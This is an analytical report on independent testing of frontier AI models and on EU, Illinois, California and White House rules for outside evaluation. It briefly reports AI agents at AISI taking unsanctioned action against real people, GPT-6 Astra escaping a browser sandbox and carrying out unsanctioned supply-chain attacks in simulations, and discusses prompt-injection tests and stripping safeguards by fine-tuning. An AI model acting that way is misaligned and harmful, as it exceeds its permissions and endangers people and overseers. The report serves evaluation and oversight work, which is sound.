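This would be a clear improvement for published benchmark scores. It would help less with assessing dangerous abilities, because a week is too short for the most thorough tests. AISI allows several weeks for such tests, which may include attacks by experts and trials of how much the model helps people. Developers would also still need internal tests alongside an independent rating, just as carmakers crash their own prototypes long before Euro NCAP gets a car.

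Moving the tests to third parties also means running dangerous models in more places. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, AI agents in a routine hacking evaluation at AISI took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026. Developers have had similar accidents on their own premises, so the incident is mainly an argument for secure test facilities, wherever they are.

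### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

If developers' conflicts of interest distort their results, an outsider's test of the same model should reveal the distortion. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. Most rivals solved about 2% at the time. In April 2025, Epoch AI ran its own test of o3 and got about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported.

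OpenAI's and Epoch AI's scores probably differ because they ran their tests under different conditions. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI got its highest score with a version that had more computing power than the one it released. Epoch AI also used a newer edition of the benchmark and suggested that OpenAI may have used a better harness or a different subset of problems. Although the higher score got the attention, OpenAI's announcement had also included a lower one that matched Epoch AI's result.

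A customer deciding whether to buy o3 needs the 10% score, which is closer to what the product can do, while someone assessing the model's most dangerous use would want the 25%.

Epoch AI could only guess at the cause. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes what Epoch AI wrote after finding a similar gap for the smaller model o3-mini: "We lack full insight into their methods." An outside test can reveal a discrepancy that only the developer can explain.

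Epoch AI was not entirely independent of OpenAI in this case. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark's 300 core problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI also corrected errors in 135 problems and removed 12 more, together 42% of the set, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both o3 scores predate these changes.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

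The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests leading American and Chinese models. CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models, whereas the developer's own data indicated a gap of about two months.

This time the main reason was the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so the developer had reported that score accurately. But the model did worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out of its report. These are some of CAISI's results, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for comparison:

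| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 74% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32%, estimated from a sample | 46% |
| PortBench (programming, unpublished tasks) | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished) | 46% | 63% |

An outside evaluator can offer two advantages even when a developer's numbers are accurate. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also used unpublished tasks, which are harder to pass with memorized answers.

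The eight-month gap is only a rough summary, though, because CAISI reduces each model's results to a single ability score that weights five subject areas equally. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro on a scale where 200 points triple the odds, so it would have about a 75% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. The single score doesn't show that DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics and is well behind in hacking.

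### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two abilities separately. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend. The 90% confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so it is fairly certain that the model is ahead but uncertain by how much.

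The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In the heavily tested program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

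Epoch AI therefore confirmed half of Anthropic's claim and did not settle the other half, although several of the scores it used came from Anthropic and other developers. A review like this can correct a developer's interpretation of its results, but not flaws in the test that produced them.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking tasks in AISI's own tests. Anthropic had reported that the model exploited every vulnerability tested in the company's own benchmark of financial software. The two results are closer than they look because they were scored differently. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's benchmark as counting a success in any of eight attempts, while AISI averaged single attempts. A model with a 73% chance of solving each task would solve practically all of them within eight independent attempts.

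The version tested also matters. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated company attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also completed a second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, that no model had solved before. Anyone still relying on the April report in May would have underestimated the model's capabilities.

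### GPT-6 Astra

The developer's judgement is sometimes the less reassuring one. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" tier for hacking, which a model reaches if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After its own investigation, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached this tier. Among other things, the model had broken out of a browser's protected environment and run commands on the underlying computer.

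The security company Irregular tested the same model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, all far above those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges. These scores are consistent with OpenAI's conclusion, although a reader who had only the scores might place Astra below the Critical tier. OpenAI relied on particular attacks that the model had carried out, and one such attack can be more informative than an average. Someone still has to decide whether those attacks meet the tier's definition, which can't be determined from success rates.

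The results on Astra's propensities seem to conflict more directly. OpenAI stated that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that others will later install.

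Both statements can be true. For example, across ten scenarios with 100 runs each, the old model might break the rules 40 times, including twice in the supply-chain scenario, while the new one breaks them 20 times, including eight in that scenario. Violations would have halved overall but quadrupled in the supply-chain scenario. Companies that let the model work on shared software would care about that increase, which the developer's summary doesn't show.

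Most of the gaps in these cases have an ordinary explanation, such as a different version, budget, set of tasks or way of counting, so they don't show that developers routinely falsify results. Some of those choices favour the developer, though, and readers noticed them because someone else had tested the model. The sample is also biased, since journalists and researchers have more reason to write about a large gap than about two matching numbers.

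### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an evaluator can test it without the developer's permission. For some Chinese models, third-party reports are the most complete risk assessments available.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, compares its own findings with the developer's. Z.ai had placed the model's programming ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's unpublished programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI judged it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI's report also supplied results on three subjects for which Z.ai had reported no benchmark results: hacking ability, the model's security when it acts as an agent, and its safeguards.

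CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI reached the same conclusion with its own tests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. However, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked it when it worked as an agent with emails and documents.

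CAISI used its own servers to run the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to serve to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's scores to rule out errors in the set-up. This is good practice, but the report describes the downloaded model, not Z.ai's online service, which may have additional filters. CAISI also didn't test a copy with the safeguards removed, which users can make, so it treats its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

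The hacking scores may be too low as well. On one of its two main hacking benchmarks, CAISI limited the model to a million weighted tokens per task. The weighting gives less weight to text the model reads, so this limit isn't directly comparable with the 50 million tokens AISI has used, but it is probably much smaller.

Outside testers may also be limited by the access they get. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their hacking tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious type of exploit in none of those tasks, while the best models averaged 20. In the 32-step company attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed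 the attack once in ten attempts (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Evaluators can interpret such results differently. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* emphasises that Kimi K3 was much more reliable than earlier open-weight models on long attacks, and suggests that the gap with frontier models may be shrinking for some tasks. The two institutes emphasise the gap that remains. These findings are compatible, but someone deciding how soon to strengthen a network's defences could draw opposite conclusions from the two summaries.

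Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, soon closed much of that gap. In December 2026, AISI found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, on two new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the easier network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so AISI could not conclude that the model would get into a well-defended network.

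Moonshot had already published the weights by then. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that such releases are irreversible, which makes assessment before release more important. It describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about the practical skills behind biological weapons, the model scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. OpenAI could still have withheld the weights after learning this. An AISI report that comes after the weights are released can help defenders prepare, but nobody can use it to withdraw the model.

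Even good outside tests leave some questions open. On its page for a later version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA gives the size of the training data as more than 32 trillion tokens but lists the collection of the training data as "Undisclosed". CAISI can't learn from its tests what that data contained, which risks the developer considered, or why the developer thought the release acceptable. Once people run the model on their own computers, neither the developer nor the evaluator can see what they do with it.

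State evaluators have interests too. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in a NIST statement that "American AI dominates". This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and AISI's matching result for GLM-5.2 is some evidence that CAISI measures fairly. Such interests are still a reason to want a second institute in another country, although Britain, as a close American ally, is hardly neutral.

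### Replacing, checking or informing the developer's work

A third-party report might replace part of the developer's assessment, check it, or only inform it. Its role depends on who has the information, when the result is needed, and who has the authority to act on it.

| Task | Most that a third-party report can usually do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the training data | Check | Information |
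| Testing during training | Inform | Timing |
| Measuring capability before release | Replace, for agreed tests | Access and skill |
| Testing safeguards | Check | Information and authority |
| Foreseeing uses | Inform | Information |
| Monitoring after release | Check; replace some of it for open-weight models | Information |
| Deciding to proceed | Inform | Authority |

An auditor with access to the developer's records could check whether its description of the training data is accurate, provided the company kept those records. Companies already show confidential information to financial auditors and potential buyers, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

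**Testing during training.** Preliminary tests before GPT-6 Astra's release led OpenAI to say that it could not rule out the Critical tier, and the company stepped up its work on safeguards and security. An evaluator who received the finished model a few weeks before launch would have been too late to prompt that work. AISI has considered testing earlier versions that resemble the final model, but it regards how similar they must be as an open question. Evaluators based inside the company could work at closer to the developer's pace, but they would still need its staff to tell them when a new version was worth testing.

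**Capability testing** is the part of a developer's assessment that a third party can most plausibly replace. The evaluator can choose the tests in advance, test rival models the same way and keep the tasks secret. A small vendor without testing staff could reasonably commission a laboratory to measure how accurately its hiring assistant summarises applications, and might get better figures than it could produce itself. For the frontier model, the evaluator also needs enough time, a version that seldom refuses, and the developer's advice on how to get the model to perform at its best. If any of these is missing, a low third-party score shouldn't replace a higher one from the developer.

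**Safeguards.** Outsiders may well be better at attacking safeguards than the people who built them, because they don't share the builders' assumptions. They can show that a safeguard fails, but they can't rule out attacks they haven't found. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that people may discover the most dangerous attacks only after release, when many more are looking. The developer must also fix whatever the evaluator breaks and test it again, so it can't leave this work entirely to a third party.

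**Foreseeing uses.** State bodies can contribute misuse scenarios that the developer would overlook, but an outside report is incomplete if it doesn't cover the developer's planned products.

**Monitoring.** Evaluators lack the usage logs of a hosted model, but they can repeat their tests. UK AISI suggests doing so after major updates, when a model gets new tools, and when outsiders discover better ways to draw out its abilities. For open-weight models, the developer lacks such logs too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that comparing a model with existing ones at release doesn't establish how much harm it could cause, since users can retrain it later. It proposes third-party audits and continuous monitoring for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter measures for weaker ones. Outside institutes could do much of this monitoring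 just as well as the developer could.

Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer decides whether to delay a release, and an evaluator can only recommend it. The evaluator also doesn't control the product, the safeguards or the money needed to fix them. If it had a veto, it would be acting as a regulator, and the developer would still need to understand the risks well enough to know what to change. The same applies to the employer with the hiring assistant. It can buy an excellent report on the tool's errors, but its managers have to decide whether a recruiter will take a second look at rejected applicants.

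## When the rules let a company rely on someone else's assessment

Under the rules in force or announced by early December 2026, an outside test or audit almost always adds to a company's own assessment instead of replacing it. The main exception is in the EU code, which lets a developer skip some of the work if its new model is no more dangerous than one it already knows well.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

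Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are binding. They have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026. A developer that doesn't sign the code has to show that it complies in some other way. The Commission considers the code an adequate way for signatories to demonstrate compliance, although following it is not conclusive proof.

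Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter, which Samwald and colleagues drafted, requires signatories to have independent evaluators test the model "in addition to internal model evaluations". A frontier model's developer must therefore run its own tests even if a state institute has produced an excellent report. The developer may take the evaluators' word only on whether they have enough staff.

The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so the developer may need one team to evaluate hacking risks and another for biological weapons risks. Evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets.

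One exemption covers a "similarly safe or safer" model, and the other covers a developer that looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days.

A developer that uses the second exemption has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the earlier example, the model solved 70 hacking exercises, the risk tier began at 80, and a safety margin of eight kept the model below it. If the lack of an outside test led the developer to widen the margin to 12, it would have to treat the model as if it had solved 82 and add stronger safeguards. The code doesn't specify how much to widen the margin, so a developer could widen it by very little. The exemption is reasonable while so few organisations can do outside testing, but the AI Office should look closely at any developer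 that uses it repeatedly.

Under Measure 7.4, the developer gives the AI Office any available reports by its outside evaluators and security reviewers, either attached to the Model Report or linked from it. Attaching a report doesn't mean the developer endorses it, and the evaluators keep control over whether to publish their findings. The developer also explains why it chose these evaluators or, if it used none, which exemption applies. Under Measure 7.2, it describes whether and how their input affected the decision to proceed. The AI Office can then compare a critical report with the developer's reasons for going ahead.

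### The safe reference model

The first exemption depends on a comparison with a safe reference model. Suppose the frontier model is already on the market and its developer now wants to release a smaller, cheaper version. For each systemic risk, the developer first checks whether the older model qualifies as a reference. There are three conditions:

1. The older model either went on the market before the code's publication on 10 July 2025, or has been through the full assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and the AI Office must have received its Model Report.
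2. The developer has "sufficient visibility" into the older model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards.
3. Nothing else gives reasonable grounds to believe that the older model's risks are unacceptable.

The cut-off date in the first condition lets models qualify even if nobody assessed them under the code. This matters less each year, because a model from early 2025 is too weak to serve as a reference for most new frontier models.

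The developer then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must all be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The new model must also have no known difference, such as a new tool or a weaker filter, that could materially increase the risk. The developer may disregard a minor gain in capability if it doesn't materially increase the risk.

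The word "all" makes the benchmark test stricter than it looks. Suppose the two models are equally capable and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks. On each one, the new model is about as likely to score above the reference as below it, so the probability that it never scores above is about one in a thousand. Equally capable models will therefore almost always need the tolerance for error to pass. The nine-point margin of error on 100 exercises is large, and the developer would need about 8,000 exercises to reduce it to one point. Few hacking benchmarks are close to that size.

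If the new model passes, its developer can skip the outside evaluation before release. After release, it doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report or give independent evaluators the free access to the model for monitoring that Measure 3.5 otherwise requires. If the model passes for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates of the Model Report. The developer still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

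A reference can also lose its status. If researchers found a cheap way to strip the frontier model's safeguards in March, and the developer concluded that the model's risks were no longer acceptable, the smaller model would lose its basis for comparison. The developer would then have six months, until September, to find another reference or complete everything it had skipped. The six months apply only to that work. If the same method makes the smaller model's risks unacceptable, the developer can't wait until September to restrict or withdraw that model.

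### Why a published report on a rival's model rarely suffices

A second company might hope to use the same exemption with another developer's model. Its own new model scores slightly lower than GPT-5.5 on public hacking benchmarks, and the company has read OpenAI's system card and AISI's findings. Could it use GPT-5.5 as its safe reference model?

A company almost certainly can't rely on GPT-5.5's system card in place of its own assessment, because of the visibility condition. The code presumes that a developer has enough visibility into its own models. It presumes this for another developer's model only if the company has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained network), which a system card doesn't contain. The company could try to argue that it knows enough without the presumption,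 but it would then have to add a wide safety margin for what it doesn't know, so its model would need to be much weaker than GPT-5.5 to pass.

The comparison allows no "known differences" that could raise the risk. Without the visibility condition, a company could meet this requirement simply because it knew nothing about a rival's training data or filters.

Published scores are also a poor basis for comparison. The second company has to run the benchmarks to the code's standard, but a rival's score may come from a different harness or budget. If the rival's model was trained on the test questions, its score overstates its capabilities, and a more dangerous new model could pass the comparison. A company that can access the rival's model only through a public interface is unlikely to detect this contamination.

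Open-weight models solve only part of the problem, because anyone can download the parameters of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 but not a full account of how the developers trained them. Both models came out after July 2025, and the AI Office probably has no Model Report for either, since neither Moonshot AI nor Z.ai is on the European Commission's list of signatories. The models would therefore fail the first condition as well, however thorough CAISI's and AISI's reports are.

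The exemption is more realistic for a company that licenses a model together with its weights and internal records. Even then, it would depend on the original developer to report incidents that could end the model's status as a reference.

### Self-assessment and outside bodies for high-risk systems

The AI Act treats high-risk systems differently from general-purpose models. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, and there are two main ways to do this.

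In the first, the provider itself verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, compares its technical documentation with the legal requirements, and signs a declaration of conformity. In the second, a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products, examines the quality system and the documentation. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out suitable tests itself.

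Most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, take the first route. The second route is mainly for biometric systems, such as facial recognition, but providers of these systems may choose to assess themselves if they fully apply the official European standards. AI inside products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices, goes through that certification.

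The hiring assistant's vendor therefore doesn't need anyone's approval. It may commission a laboratory to measure the tool's accuracy and put the results in its file, but it signs the declaration and is responsible if the laboratory made a mistake. A notified body's certificate would change little, because the vendor would still have to write the documentation that the body examines.

Under the July 2026 postponement, these duties will apply to hiring tools and the other listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Compliance before those dates is voluntary.

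Self-assessment is cheap and leaves the work with the people who know the product. But outsiders might not look at a hiring tool's figures until an authority asks for them or an applicant complains. Annex IV lets a vendor choose its own metrics, so an employer has good reason to ask whether anyone else has tested the tool.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois has gone further than any other US state in requiring outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the audit duty covers "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law takes effect on 1 January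 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start a year later.

The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor must explain any material deviation, recommend improvements and describe the methods used. It can see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law, although the developer may require it to read documents on site and may restrict its note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a redacted copy with a summary.

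This is an audit of compliance, not a test of what the model can do. Suppose the frontier developer's framework commits it to running 100 hacking exercises before each release and adding safeguards if the model solves 80, and the model solves 70. The auditor would check that staff ran the exercises, recorded the results correctly and followed the rule. It wouldn't need to check whether a better harness would have raised the score to 85, or whether 80 was a sensible limit.

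An audit like this could still catch a developer that skipped its tests or ignored the results, which no outside capability test would reveal. Its usefulness depends on how precise the framework is. The law requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the existing promises are vague. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's policy provides for outside evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI's does so "when available and feasible". An auditor would find it hard to show that a company had broken either promise.

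Illinois lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules if the state's emergency management agency designates it as substantially equivalent. This doesn't allow an evaluator's report to replace the developer's assessment.

The law may also face a federal challenge. President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to contest state AI laws, but as of June 2026 the White House had not indicated that it had sued any state over one, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

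### California, New York and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models and companies of the same size. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their models before release, but Latham & Watkins note that it doesn't require an audit. A developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, but it can decide how much to use them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar on this point.

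The White House Accord is newer and entirely voluntary. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI.

The White House announced the accord's first deadlines on 3 December 2026. The companies committed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they are also to announce how they will introduce controls that keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

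Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31. The accord calls for both an internal team and an auditor, so it doesn't treat either as a substitute for the other.

| Rule | Status | Dates | Role of outsiders |
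|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary, but backed by binding law | Published 10 July 2025 | Test the model for each systemic risk, with two exemptions |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products | None required for hiring tools; certify some biometric systems and products |
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding | In effect from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Audit compliance every year |
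| California SB 53 | Binding | In force since 1 January 2026 | None required; developers describe how they use third parties |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding | From 1 January 2027 | None required; developers describe how they use third parties |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Monitor model safety, with no date for finishing |

### What a model's supplier must tell the companies that build on it

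Most companies that sell AI products build them on someone else's model, so they have to rely on its developer for at least some facts. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum that the provider of a general-purpose model must tell these companies. The hiring assistant's vendor, for example, learns what the model is meant for, how to integrate it and where the training data came from.

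The list is largely a shorter version of Section 1 of Annex XI that leaves out design choices, computing power and energy consumption. It adds entries on how the model works with other software and hardware, and on the maximum size of inputs and outputs. Like Section 1, it has no entry for test results, error rates or known failures.

The legal duty is wider than the list, though. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the documentation must also give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. A vendor that needs an error rate for its own file can use this wording to ask for it. The supplier may refuse to reveal trade secrets, but it is hard to describe the rate at which its model misreads documents as a trade secret.

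The duty doesn't apply to models released under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. Many open-weight models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not qualify for this exemption. A firm that downloads an exempt model gets the weights and can test them as much as it likes, but it may get no documentation beyond what the developer chooses to publish. A firm that rents a closed model is owed documentation but doesn't get the weights, which limits the tests it can run.

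### When a modification makes a company the provider

A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. The new provider's documentation duties cover only the modification.

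Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens of text. If computing power grows in proportion to the text, a company would have to train the model on another five trillion tokens to reach the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens uses one fifty-thousandth of that amount.

The threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. A small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. A company that does this may escape the duties of a model provider, even though the original developer's tests no longer describe the model people are using.

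Separate rules decide who is the provider of a system. A company that develops a high-risk system and sells it under its own name is the provider, even if someone else trained the model inside it. An employer that sets up a general-purpose office assistant to rank job applicants also takes on a provider's duties, because that use makes the assistant a high-risk system. The same happens if the employer puts its own name on a high-risk system it has bought, or substantially modifies one.

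### A hiring assistant built on an open-weight model

Suppose a firm with 20 employees downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 40,000 old job applications, each labelled with the recruiter's decision. The firm connects the model to email, a calendar and a database of applicants, and sells the result in the EU as a hiring assistant. It also has a detailed report by a state institute on the original model. The report covers general knowledge, invented facts, hacking, biology, safeguards and resistance to hidden instructions.

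The applications total about 100 million tokens, so the firm is not the model's provider. It is still the provider of a high-risk system, and once the duties apply it will have to complete the Annex IV documentation and do its own assessment of the product. It may use the institute's report as evidence about one component.

| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, size and input formats | Carries over | Fine-tuning usually leaves these unchanged, but the firm has to check that it downloaded the version the institute tested |
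| General knowledge and reading ability | Mostly carries over | Fine-tuning can damage some abilities, so the firm should repeat a sample of the tests |
| Dangerous abilities the institute found | Carries over as a warning | The firm should assume they are still there |
| Dangerous abilities the institute did not find | Retest if relevant | Tools and further training can add abilities |
| Rate of invented facts | Retest | It depends on the prompts, the documents and the fine-tuning |
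| Refusals and other safeguards | Retest | Fine-tuning can weaken them, even unintentionally |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in a CV | Retest | The assistant can now send emails and change records |
| Accuracy for older applicants or foreign diplomas | Test for the first time | The institute had no reason to measure it |
| Original training data | Remains unknown | Neither the firm nor the institute has it; the firm can ask the developer |
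| Origin and faults of the 40,000 applications | Only the firm can know | It collected and labelled them |
| Permissions, such as automatic rejection | Only the firm can know | It built the connections |
| Intended jobs, customers and planned changes | Only the firm can know | They are business decisions |
| Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Only the firm can decide | It signs the declaration of conformity |

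The original result could be misleading about how often the assistant invents facts. Suppose the institute found that the model misstated 2% of the documents it summarised. The firm has people check 500 of its assistant's summaries against the CVs, and they find errors in 30, or 6%. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so the assistant's error rate is clearly higher than 2%. For an employer with 20,000 applicants a year, the firm would have predicted 400 false summaries from the institute's report, but its own check gives a better estimate of 1,200.

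A random sample of 500 would be too small to check the accuracy for each group. If 5% of applicants have foreign diplomas, the sample would contain only about 25 of them, and two or three more errors would change the measured accuracy by around ten percentage points. The firm should collect a few hundred such applications and test them separately.

To test for hidden instructions, the firm could plant them in 100 CVs and count how often the assistant follows them. If it never does, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. That rate might be tolerable if the assistant only drafts notes for a recruiter, but not if it can reject the other applicants by itself.

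The most serious problem may be in the fine-tuning data, since the assistant will probably have copied any bias in the recruiters' 40,000 decisions, such as a bias against applicants over 50. The institute's report can't reveal this because the institute tested the model before the firm fine-tuned it. The firm can look for the pattern in its records and then test the assistant with pairs of applications that differ only in age.

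The report still saves the firm a lot of work. The firm doesn't have to repeat an expensive set of knowledge tests, and it can reuse the institute's methods. It also learns that the model it has connected to a customer's email may be good at hacking, which is a reason to limit the assistant's permissions. If the firm later moves to a newer version of the open-weight model, it will have to check which of the institute's findings still apply and repeat its own tests before customers receive the update.
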